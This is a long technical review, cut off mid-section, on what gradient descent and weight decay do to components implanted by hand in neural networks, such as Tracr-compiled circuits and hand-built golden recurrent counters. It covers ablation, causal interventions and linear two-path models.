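# Do trained networks keep, bypass or overwrite components implanted by hand?

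## What it means to implant a component, and how to tell whether it is used

A neural network normally learns its abilities from examples, but engineers can also add an ability by hand. They may translate a small program into network parameters, wire in a logical rule or a fixed module such as a calculator, or edit a single fact inside a language model. An *implanted component* is a part of a network whose function was specified by a person, a compiler or a weight-writing program rather than learned from the network's task data.

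Training usually continues around such a part, and often through it. Training favors correct outputs, and it treats a part that somebody designed and checked like any other. So the network may learn to rely on the component, bypass it, or change it until it does something else. This matters to anyone who wants to install a trusted part, such as a module that flags forbidden requests, in a system that will keep learning. The outcome is also hard to determine, because a network that ignores the component can score as well as one that uses it.

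### Weights, training and the residual stream

A network's *weights* are the adjustable numbers in its arithmetic, and *gradient descent* is the usual way of setting them. Each step measures the network's error, or loss, on a batch of examples, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a loss L and a step size η, the update is w ← w − η ∂L/∂w. If small changes to a weight don't affect the loss, this update leaves the weight unchanged. *Weight decay*, a common addition, also pulls every weight toward zero, so the update becomes w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw), where λ sets the strength of the pull. The weights of an idle component are then multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, so they shrink even though this doesn't lower the loss.

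*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network on a smaller dataset. The step size is often ten to a thousand times smaller than in the original training, as Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. Experimenters can also *freeze* chosen weights, which means not updating them.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, turn each token of the input (a word, a fragment or a letter) into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between positions. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the *residual stream* as the shared channel that all these parts read from and write to. Each part adds its output to whatever is already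 there, so the content after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the encoded input. The sum is bad news for implants. Any one component supplies one term, and information can still reach the output through the others. A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections within the network that jointly produce some behavior.

### How a program becomes weights

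The cleanest implants start as programs. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those a transformer can perform. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations, *select* and *aggregate*, together do what an attention head does. *Select* compares every pair of positions and records which ones match, and *aggregate* averages values over the matches.

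For example, a program can compute the fraction of letters in a string that are "a". On the input "abaa", an elementwise step writes 1 for each "a" and 0 for anything else, giving 1, 0, 1, 1. The selector then matches each position with all four positions, and aggregation averages their marks, so each position receives (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. In a transformer, an MLP writes the marks into the residual stream, and one attention head reads them with a weight of ¼ on each letter.

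Weiss and colleagues stopped at the plan of heads and layers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that writes the actual weights. It traces the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP or attention block from a hand-engineered library, assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable separate directions in the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices. It gives the selected positions equal scores so that attention is spread evenly over them, and by default multiplies all scores by 100 so that the other positions get almost no weight. One example program computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, returning 1, ½, ⅓, ½ on "xacx". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one marks whether the token is "x", and one holds the answer.

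A *compiled network* of this sort is useful because its builder knows what every number in it means, but it differs from a modern language model. Tracr leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step, and cannot express computations that merely raise or lower the probability of a token. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists further assumptions of RASP and Tracr that current architectures violate, such as bias terms in the MLPs and absolute position codes. Work on pretrained models has therefore turned to other techniques, including weight-space programming, in which a language model edits another network's weights directly. Still, trained networks can learn programs like those written in RASP. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated trained transformers into RASP, and often recovered simple programs from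 small ones that had learned to handle longer inputs than they trained on.

### Choices that shape the outcome

An experimenter can insert a component before, during or after training. If it is inserted before, the rest of the network develops around it. A component inserted after training can work without retraining if it closely matches the part it replaces. In an experiment cited by Lindner and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of a trained modular-addition transformer with idealized versions and found that performance could even improve.

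Freezing the component fixes only its own weights. Training can still change the inputs it receives from earlier layers, and later layers can learn not to use its output.

Placement matters at least as much. In a *bottleneck*, all task-relevant information has to pass through the component. A *side channel* is any path to the output that avoids the component, so the network can solve the task without using it. The residual stream provides a side channel by default. Closing all side channels forces the information through the component, but it also creates pressure during training to change what the signals passing through it represent.

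Many designs add a *gate*, a learned or fixed number or function that sets how much the component contributes. Judging whether a small gate means the component is unused requires looking at the downstream weights too, because they can compensate for it. If the component returns y, the gate multiplies it by g and the next layer multiplies the result by v, the product is v·g·y, which stays the same when g is halved and v is doubled.

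### Five outcomes

Suppose the implant is the averaging head from the example above, and the network has to decide whether more than half the letters in a string are "a". An earlier layer marks each "a", the head averages the marks, and a later layer compares the average with one half.

The head is *adopted* if, after training, the network's decision depends on the average the head computes. It is *bypassed* if it still returns 0.75 on "abaa" but another path has learned to do the counting, so that removing the head barely changes the outputs. It is *overwritten* if training has changed its weights so that it no longer computes an average, for example because it now attends only to the last letter.

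A *wrapped* component still computes its function, but a small learned change on top alters what reaches the output. Jain and colleagues, who introduced the term, took networks that could count the letter "a" and fine-tuned them to count "b", using strings with exactly one more "b" than "a". A network can get every such string right by counting "a" and adding one. Networks with little earlier practice at counting "b" did well only on strings with this pattern, and the count of "a" was still present inside them.

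In the last case, the head is *repurposed*. It runs and influences the answer, but its input or output no longer means what the designer intended. For example, if the earlier layer starts marking every vowel, the head will do the same arithmetic but return the fraction of vowels. Repurposing is probably the outcome most likely to mislead someone who examines only the component.

Real cases can be mixtures, since a component may drift partway from its function while a rival path takes over part of its work.

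### Why task accuracy cannot separate them

All five networks could give the same answers. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on eight tasks, at the sizes their RASP programs required. The best networks scored between 96 and 100 percent, but the attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task, a histogram of token counts, and partly matched it on string reversal. For sorting, networks with one layer fewer than the program requires still averaged 99 percent, apparently by counting how often each symbol occurred and writing the symbols out in order.

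Hand-built networks show the same thing with the mechanism known in advance. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) coded six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks scored above 96 percent. But the networks' internal representations distinguished sorting from counting. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones.

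*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) shows that models with identical outputs can work differently inside. A lookup table for addition modulo 5 and a single shared rule can produce identical probabilities for every answer, but intervening on their internals can change the table's predictions in 100 independent ways and the shared rule's in only 4. Lžičař also compiled two Tracr programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current one is b", one direct and one with extra intermediate steps. They agree on all 98 output positions across every binary string of one to four tokens. Identifying the mechanism therefore takes some knowledge of the internals and, in most cases, an intervention on them.

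### Tests of use

The simplest check is to extract the component, run it on the inputs its designer intended and compare its outputs with the specification. This shows whether training has overwritten it. Finding out whether the network uses or bypasses the component requires tests inside the working network.

| Outcome | Component run alone | Component removed | Its value swapped for one from another input |
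|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Correct | Large loss | Answer changes as the design predicts |
| Bypassed | Correct | Little change | Answer stays the same |
| Overwritten | Wrong | Small or large loss | Answer does not follow the design |
| Wrapped | Correct | Usually a large loss | Answer changes, but through the learned addition |
| Repurposed | Correct | Usually a large loss | Answer follows some other quantity |

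Removal is called *ablation*. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it, so a fall from 90 to 45 percent accuracy scores 0.5. The result also depends on what the experimenter puts in the component's place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the main options: zero, the component's average value, its value on a contrasting input, or the constant that minimizes the loss. Even zero can carry false information, since for the averaging head it would mean that the string contains no "a". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such replacements on one scale, from the normal signal (+1) to that of the opposite case (−1), and find that the positions of zero and the average value vary by prompt. Ablation scores from different methods are therefore hard to compare.

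A small ablation effect can also mislead. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has three attention heads that help it complete sentences with the right person's name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three shifts the model's original margin of 2.57 in favor of the correct name by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backup heads switch on. They argue that the compensating parts were opposing the signal all along, and that removing the signal only releases that opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the same GPT-2 circuit fit this description.

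On either account, an implanted component can be in use and still look dispensable. The remedy is to ablate the suspected rival path too, first alone and then together with the implant. Gong and colleagues rank candidate backups by how much their ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. Their ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

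Swapping internal values gives more specific evidence. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, supposedly by adding the first two and then the third. The network runs on (1, 2, 3), but the value at the supposed location of the first sum is replaced with the one produced there for (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. With the averaging head, one would insert the 0.25 from "bbba" while the network reads "abaa" and see whether the verdict changes to "no". *PLOT* (2026) defines the usual score as the share of input pairs on which network and hypothesis agree, and notes that a high score supports the hypothesis only for the pairs tested. The pairs need to be chosen carefully, because strings whose only vowel is "a" could never show that the head had begun to count all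 vowels instead of only "a".

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity off the network's internal values. It can help show whether a component's inputs still carry their intended meaning, but not whether the network uses the component, since a bypassed head still produces a readable 0.75. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that, in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, ablating features that both a truthfulness probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27 percent of outputs, against 6 percent for equally many features that only the probe relied on. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, some middle-layer values influenced the answer although a probe could barely read them. A linear probe may also fail only because the information is in nonlinear form, as *A Survey on the Linear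 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

The distance the weights have moved is easy to compute but also easy to misinterpret. Zero distance rules out overwriting. A large distance does not prove it, because doubling the weights into a standard ReLU neuron (one that outputs zero for negative inputs) and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. A small distance can still break a component that depends on a finely set threshold. Even with unchanged weights, the computation can change. Lindner and colleagues froze a compiled sorting network and trained only a matrix that squeezed its residual stream into fewer dimensions. Accuracy was nearly perfect, but the layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, even though training penalized differences between them. The network had switched from encoding the target position with one slot per position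 to encoding it as a single number.

How quickly a lost ability returns helps to distinguish wrapping from overwriting. Jain and colleagues trained small story-writing models, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. In one setup, the fine-tuned model and a control that had never seen twists both started with twists in 12 percent of stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model had reached 56 percent and the control 31 percent. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so only the early steps are informative. In the letter-counting networks, deleting 5 to 15 neurons after fine-tuning with small update steps was enough to restore the old skill, which is more direct evidence of a wrapper. Quick recovery alone shows that something useful survived, but it may not be the implant. To find out, an experimenter would have to rerun the isolated check on the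 component and compare the recovery with that of a matched network that never had the implant.

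## Theory: what gradient descent does to a component it did not build

Gradient descent and weight decay update implanted weights by the same rules as learned ones. We can use these rules to derive exactly what happens to an implant in a very small network, but predictions for larger networks are less certain.

### Two paths to the same answer

The smallest useful model has two paths. It is an invented illustration, not a published result. The input is a number x whose square averages 1, and the correct output is x itself. The implant already returns x, and a gate g multiplies its contribution. The network can also learn a rival path with two weights, b and c, which contributes bcx. The total output is (g + bc)x, so the error per unit of input is

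e = 1 − g − bc,

and the loss is e²/2. Under *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to the error times whatever multiplies that weight in the output:

g′ = e, b′ = ec, c′ = eb.

Suppose the gate starts closed, at g = 0, and both rival weights start at b₀. They then stay equal, so b′ = eb. Dividing this by g′ = e gives db/dg = b, and therefore b = b₀·exp(g). Training ends when the error reaches zero, which happens where

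g + b₀²·exp(2g) = 1.

The implant ends up supplying about 0.94 of the output for b₀ = 0.1 and 0.23 for b₀ = 0.7. For b₀ = 1 it supplies nothing, because the rival gives the full answer from the start and leaves no error to open the gate. The two paths contribute equally at b₀ ≈ 0.43. All these networks have zero loss, and the implant is equally correct in each. In this model, the implant's final share depends only on how much the rival had learned when the implant was added (at b₀ = 0.7, the rival already supplied 0.49 of the answer).

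The implant's contribution grows at rate e and the rival's at rate 2b²e. With b₀ = 0.1, the rival starts at 2 percent of the implant's speed and would grow faster than the implant only after supplying half the answer. The same error also trains both paths, so any error that one path removes can no longer train the other.

A closed gate does no lasting harm here because the weight on the implant's output is already nonzero. If that weight, v, also starts at zero, the equations become g′ = ev and v′ = eg. Both rates are then zero, so the implant stays unused however good it is.

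A component can also lose its meaning without a rival path. Suppose an earlier weight u feeds the implant, which has its own weight w, so that the output is gwux. The designer sets u = w = 1, and the gate g again starts at zero. Gradient flow keeps u² − g² and w² − g² constant, so training ends at g ≈ 0.68 and u = w ≈ 1.21. The network's output is exactly right, but the implant receives 1.21x instead of x and multiplies it by 1.21 instead of 1. If the experimenter freezes w at 1, training ends at g ≈ 0.79 and u ≈ 1.27, so the implant's input is even further from the specified x. These changes of scale are harmless in a linear network, but they would make a component with an internal threshold switch at the wrong point.

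### The race between paths in larger networks

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives the general version for *gated deep linear networks*. Every module in such a network multiplies its input by a matrix, and gates switch modules on or off for each input. The gates make the network's function nonlinear, but the theory treats them as fixed in advance. The gradient for one connection is a sum over all paths that run through it. Each path contributes its remaining error multiplied by the other weights along the path. Under some conditions on the data and the starting weights, the training dynamics split into separate scalar equations, one for each independent pattern in the data. The two-path model is a small case of this theory, with one trainable weight on the implant's path and two on the rival's.

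A connection learns faster when its path's inputs correlate more strongly with its targets, and when more paths pass through it. Saxe and colleagues studied the number of paths with a task that links M kinds of input to M kinds of output. All M² paths pass through a shared hidden layer, while only M pass through each input or output layer. Networks that shared more structure learned faster, so when shared and separate paths exist side by side, the shared ones come to dominate. With ten kinds of input, this happened reliably once the network had trained on about 40 percent of the input-output pairs. The same fraction was enough for near-perfect results on untrained pairs when they used transformed images of handwritten digits and 10,000 tasks. An implant useful to many tasks therefore seems more likely to be adopted than one that serves a single task.

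The race depends on small starting weights. Saxe and colleagues found that networks with large starting weights fitted the data without much change to their internal representations and formed no shared structure. For an implant, large starting weights would be like a high b₀ in the two-path model, since the network already has plenty of usable random features.

An implant inserted late resembles a network path that was blocked until then. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained a network with two parallel linear paths of four layers each. When they blocked one path for the first 150 epochs (passes through the training data), the other path learned every feature, and the blocked path did not catch up after they unblocked it. Blocking it in the middle of training affected only features not yet learned, and blocking it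 from epoch 750 to 900 changed almost nothing. In the equations describing this setup, early blocking mattered more as the paths got deeper. Networks with common nonlinear activation functions behaved similarly.

They also blocked one path for 200 epochs while permanently removing a single feature from the other. The reopened path learned only that feature. This suggests a late implant will mostly take on work the rest of the network can't do. The comparison probably exaggerates the late implant's disadvantage, though, because the reopened path had to learn its function from scratch and an implant already has one.

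In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) extended the race to ordinary ReLU networks. In one task, either a linear boundary or a more complicated nonlinear rule could separate the two classes, and a parameter Δ set the width of the linear margin. They solved the learning equations for two gated networks, one for each rule, and found that a ReLU network with 128 hidden units followed whichever gated network learned faster. Below Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, the ReLU network adopted the nonlinear rule even though a linear one would have worked. So a designer can't assume that training will adopt an implant because it offers the simplest solution, since the implant also has to reduce the error quickly.

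### What weight decay does once the task is solved

In the two-path model, every combination with g + bc = 1 fits the data equally well, and without weight decay the shares stay where they first land. Weight decay breaks the tie. Suppose the implant's path costs kg²/2 in weight norm, where k is large for a circuit that needs large weights. The rival path costs (b² + c²)/2, which equals bc when b = c. Among exact solutions bc = 1 − g, so the total cost is

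kg²/2 + 1 − g.

The slope of the total penalty with respect to g is kg − 1. The mixture with the lowest penalty is therefore g = 1/k when k is at least 1, and g = 1 when k is smaller. With k = 4, the implant supplies a quarter of the output and the total penalty is 0.875, compared with 1 for the rival alone and 2 for the implant alone. An implant with a large k loses most of its share but keeps some, because a very small contribution adds almost no penalty.

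The implant loses share because decay of strength λ holds the gate slightly below its ideal value, which leaves an error of about λk when the implant produces nearly all of the output. This error makes each rival weight grow at λk times its size, while decay shrinks it at λ times its size. If k is above 1, any rival that isn't exactly zero grows, which is one way for a network to drift away from a correct hand-built solution. Compiled circuits probably have a large k, since Tracr's default multiplication of attention scores by 100, for example, requires large weights.

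Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that training with weak weight decay generally has two phases. The weights first follow almost the same course as they would without decay, until they fit the data. After a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength, they begin to drift slowly through the set of equally good solutions toward those with smaller weights. The proof doesn't cover classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because these can keep lowering their loss by growing their weights forever.

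*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a simple example of a model with three weights and one training case, in which every input is 1 and the weighted sum must equal 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit. From every starting point, training first reached this set of solutions and then moved straight to the one with the smallest norm, (1, 1, 1). A hand-built solution of (3, 0, 0) would already be exact, but weight decay would still spread the total evenly over all three weights, because that lowers the squared norm from 9 to 3.

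### Efficient and inefficient circuits

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to competition between circuits under weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces strong outputs from small weights. In a demonstration close to an implant experiment, they hard-coded two lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training inputs, and trained just the numbers that scaled each table's output. The fully correct table started with a much smaller scale, which slowed its learning.

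When the correct table needed half as much weight norm as the memorizing one, the correct table began to grow around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing one. When it needed twice as much, it never grew, and the network kept giving wrong answers on new inputs. The second result is discouraging for implants, because training left the component unused even though it was right on every input.

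Varma and colleagues also proved which mixture has the smallest total weight norm when several circuits give identical outputs on the training data. Let P be a circuit's norm at full strength, and suppose that multiplying its weights by s multiplies its output by s^κ. If κ is below 2, each circuit's share of the output is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). At κ = 1.2, the value in their simulation, halving a circuit's norm makes its share eight times as large relative to the others. If κ is 2 or more, every circuit whose P is above the smallest gets nothing. In a plain ReLU network, κ equals the number of layers. An implant spread over several layers could therefore lose its entire share to a circuit with a smaller norm, unlike the implant behind a single gate in the two-path model.

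The amount of training data matters because memorization requires larger weights with every added example, while a general rule requires weights of the same size however many examples it covers. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 113 until they answered every pair of numbers correctly, then continued training them on a subset of those pairs. Below a critical subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero, even though the subset contained no new or contradictory examples. The strength of the weight decay barely changed this critical size.

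Keeping a general circuit seems to take less data than learning one. Networks that started with the general solution kept about 70 percent accuracy when trained on 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach that level. However, the general circuits in this comparison were learned rather than implanted by hand.

Circuit efficiency can't be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking also occurs, more slowly, without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks learned modular arithmetic without decay while their weight norms kept growing, and takes this as evidence against the efficiency account. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalized and then, after about ten million steps without decay, lost the ability on their original training set.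 The theory is therefore most useful when training uses weight decay, and is little help in predicting how long an implant will last without it.

### Inputs that training rarely or never shows

In the cases so far, the implant was active on the training data, but a safety component may serve inputs that hardly ever occur in training. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Spec2Weights* that if an input coordinate is zero in every training example, the first-layer weights that multiply it end at their starting values times a constant, which depends only on the optimizer's settings and the length of training. The gradient of each such weight has the input coordinate as a factor, so it is always zero, and more data in which the coordinate is zero can't teach the network anything about it.

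The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent and several variants, including *AdamW*, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size and applies weight decay separately. The theorem excludes Adam with the decay added to the gradient, where the division makes even an idle weight move by about a full step each time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks to name the day of the week for dates from 1900 to 2099 and tested them on other centuries. Accuracy was between 6.7 and 15.4 percent, while random guessing would give 14.3 percent. When they supplied the century as a single number, so that the input was active throughout training, accuracy was lower, at 0.6 to 2.9 percent. An active input is therefore not enough for a network to generalize if the training examples don't determine the rule for other cases. A network with hand-written weights got every date right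 after one constant was corrected.

The theorem implies that training without decay leaves an implant's weights on a never-active input exactly as the designer set them. The task gradient also doesn't correct those weights if they are wrong, or adjust them when the rest of the network changes. Suppose a hidden unit computes a weighted sum of an ordinary input and a warning input that is never active in training, and the next layer multiplies the sum by v. All weights start at 1, so a warning input of 1 produces an output of 1. If later training doubles the desired response to the ordinary input, gradient flow raises both the ordinary input's weight and v to √2. The same warning then produces an output of about 1.41, although its own weight hasn't changed and the training loss is zero.

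Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a ReLU unit in a network with one hidden layer gets no gradient if it never fires on the training inputs. A detector for a rare event could easily be such a unit. In a deeper network, the unit may start to get a gradient during training, because changes in earlier layers can make it fire.

Under AdamW, idle weights also shrink by the factor 1 − ηλ at every step. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay λ in language-model training, so at a step size η of 4 × 10⁻⁴ an idle weight falls to 37 percent of its value in 25,000 steps and to 2 percent in 100,000. A component that fires only when a weight exceeds half its original value would fail after about 17,000 steps. Fine-tuning shrinks idle weights much less, by only 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps at a step size of 10⁻⁵ and the same λ.

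Released models provide evidence for this. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the input embeddings of 291 open models. An input embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's entrance. The model OLMoE-1B-7B had 251 embeddings close to zero, and none of their tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Of these embeddings, 250 had lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², about what repeated multiplication by 1 − ηλ predicts for OLMoE's training schedule. Every token that did occur in the sample had an embedding with a length between 0.11 and 0.60.

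Liu and colleagues found near-zero embeddings for usable tokens in 67 of the 190 models that store input and output embeddings separately, and in none of the 101 that use one table for both. In a shared table, every token's embedding receives a gradient from the output side at every step, even if the token never appears. Sharing weights with a part of the network that receives frequent gradients could similarly keep an implant from fading, but it would also expose the implant to gradients unrelated to its function.

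A one-weight model gives a rough threshold for inputs that are rare but not absent. If the implant's input is active in a fraction p of the examples and there is no rival, plain gradient descent with weight decay λ moves the gate g at the rate p(1 − g) − λg, which settles at g = p/(p + λ). With λ = 0.0001, the implant keeps 99 percent of its response if its input appears once in 100 examples, half if it appears once in 10,000, and 1 percent if it appears once in a million. These figures don't carry over directly to AdamW, which scales up small gradients, but the pattern does appear in language models. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) found that stronger weight decay raised the loss on rare tokens considerably and left frequent tokens almost unaffected. The average training loss barely changed, so a developer who watched only that number would probably miss the decline of a rarely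 used implant.

Decay also affects weights in regular use. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that AdamW's weights amount to a moving average of updates over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. A hand-written value is the oldest entry in this average, so it fades over a long training run, and the component survives only if the gradients keep rebuilding it.

### What the linear models leave out

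The choice of optimizer can change the result of the two-path model. A small b₀ slowed the rival by making its gradients small, but Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely removes this effect. If g, b and c all move at the same speed, then b = b₀ + g, and training ends where g + (b₀ + g)² = 1. For b₀ = 0.1, the implant's share drops from 0.94 to 0.56, so arriving early still helps the implant, but much less.

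When weight decay is part of the gradient under Adam, the balance between the loss gradient and the decay matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that, in networks that learned addition modulo 31, scaling each neuron's loss gradient and decay by the same factor reproduced the original circuit, including its 92 nearly unused neurons.

Saxe and colleagues also simplify the gates in their theory by specifying in advance which path is open for each input, whereas a real network often has to learn this. A learned gate may open on the wrong inputs, or open correctly in training but stay closed on a rare case. The exact equations also assume that the weights line up with the main patterns in the data. Jarvis and colleagues consider this reasonable when a network is successfully learning features, but nothing guarantees it for weights that a person or compiler wrote.

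Linear models also can't represent a network changing how it stores a quantity. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) studied networks that had learned a bracket-matching task. Removing weight decay then lowered accuracy by only 0.009, so the learned algorithm no longer depended on it. But continued weight decay caused the networks to re-encode the nesting depth of the brackets in a nonlinear form. An implant that read the depth along a fixed direction would have lost its input, even though the network still held the information.

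Varma and colleagues mention that, besides weight norm, circuits compete for limited room in the network's internal channels and can interfere with one another. A compiled component is particularly vulnerable to interference because it relies on each variable having its own directions in the residual stream.

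## Training that starts from an exact hand-built solution

The two-path model suggests that ordinary training can move a network away from an exact solution. Experimenters can test this by starting with a *golden network*, a hand-built or otherwise verified network that solves a task exactly, and training it further on that task. The implant should survive easily here because it is the whole network, so no established components compete with it, and because the task stays the same.

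Most of the evidence concerns *recurrent networks*, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a few numbers, called the state, from one step to the next. The usual tasks are *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, every string in the language aⁿbⁿ has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so a network has to count.

### How narrow an exact solution can be

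A network that counts brackets can have a single number h as its whole state. It starts at zero, and each symbol updates it:

h ← Uh + a for an opening bracket, h ← Uh + b for a closing bracket.

The network is exact if h ends at zero for every string with equally many opening and closing brackets, and for no other string. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) proves that this requires a recurrent weight U of exactly 1 and an increment ratio a/b of exactly −1.

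The proof needs only a few short strings. Since "()" must end at zero, b = −Ua. Both "(())" and "()()" must also end at zero, and subtracting one of their equations from the other gives b − a = U(b − a). So either U is 1 or a equals b. If a equals b, then U is −1, and the unbalanced string "((" would end at zero as well. That leaves U = 1 and b = −a.

Settings very close to these fail badly on long strings. With U = 0.99, only about 37 percent of a count is left after 100 steps. If a = 1 and b = −1, a string of 100 opening brackets followed by 100 closing brackets ends at about −40 instead of zero. With U = 1 but b = −0.99, the same string ends at 1, the correct value for a string with one unclosed bracket. On "()", either error is only 0.01, so it adds little to the loss on short training strings.

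When El-Naggar and colleagues trained such networks on strings of two, four or eight brackets, the weights came closer to the exact values with longer training strings, but generally didn't reach them. In one setup, networks that were perfect on their eight-bracket training strings averaged 94.4 percent on strings of 20 brackets and 85.7 percent on strings of 50.

The form of the loss can favor an inexact counter. In one version of the task, the network had to report whether a string had more opening than closing brackets. Its output was a sigmoid, which turns a state of zero into a probability of one half, so the exact counter assigns that probability to every balanced string. If closing brackets count slightly more than opening ones, balanced strings end below zero and the loss falls. With an increment of a = 1 and a decrement of b = −1.1, the loss on "()" drops from 0.69 to 0.64. This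 counter still classifies every string of up to eight brackets correctly, but it misclassifies strings with 12 opening and 11 closing brackets. The lower loss is probably why the trained networks in this version had, on average, larger decrements than increments.

*Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) proved similar conditions for a counter that can't go below zero. The trained networks never met the conditions exactly, and in the most common setups the exact settings were not at a minimum of the loss. An earlier paper, *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022), tested 30 single-cell networks trained on strings of up to 50 brackets. On strings of 1,000 brackets, 29 of them got nothing right and the other got 4 percent right.

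Writing an exact counter is much easier than learning one. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra set the weights of small networks directly, without training them. GPT-6 Astra passed all 448 test cases in which the supplied weights and the specification determined the right answer, including computations that run for a million steps.

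### A counter built into an LSTM

The forerunner of the golden-network experiments used an *LSTM*, a recurrent network whose gates control how much old memory to keep and how much new input to add. Lan, Chemla and Katzir built one by hand for aⁿbⁿ in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024). One memory cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The count stays exact only if the gates are fully open, which requires large inputs to the gates, so the network has weights as large as 254. The network was correct on every string up to n = 1,500, and the construction works for any n.

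Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. They varied the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalty on large weights and two other common precautions against overfitting. The network with the best validation loss got 77.3 percent of the predictable symbols right on the same test. Its longest training string had n = 21, and it first failed at n = 73, where it began to accept strings with one b too few.

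Even without a penalty on the size of the weights, the golden network had a higher training loss (0.358) than a trained network with only 65 percent test accuracy (0.357). Adding a penalty made the gap much larger. The two common penalties are *L1*, which adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and *L2*, which adds λ times the sum of their squares. With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.1, the lowest loss near the golden network was about 37,000, compared with 42 near the best trained network.

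To see where training might go, Lan and colleagues varied the golden weights along two random directions and looked for the point with the lowest loss. With an L1 penalty, the network at that point scored 100 percent at strength λ = 0.1, 96.2 percent at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 1. With an L2 penalty, it scored 99.9 percent at every strength they tried. Finding a nearby point with lower loss proves that the golden network isn't a minimum, but failing to find one along two directions, in a space of about a hundred dimensions, wouldn't prove that it is.

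### Golden networks under further training

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, then trained golden networks on six languages. These were aⁿbⁿ; aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters; Dyck-1, the language of well-matched parentheses; Dyck-2, which mixes parentheses and square brackets and needs a stack; nested sums such as ((1+1)+1); and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

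Each golden network gives the correct probability for every next symbol. Abudy and colleagues therefore scored networks by the number of bits needed to encode a set of strings with the network's predictions, and measured the gap between this score and that of the true rule. A positive gap on the test strings means the network has lost accuracy, and a negative gap on the training strings means it fits that sample better than the true rule does.

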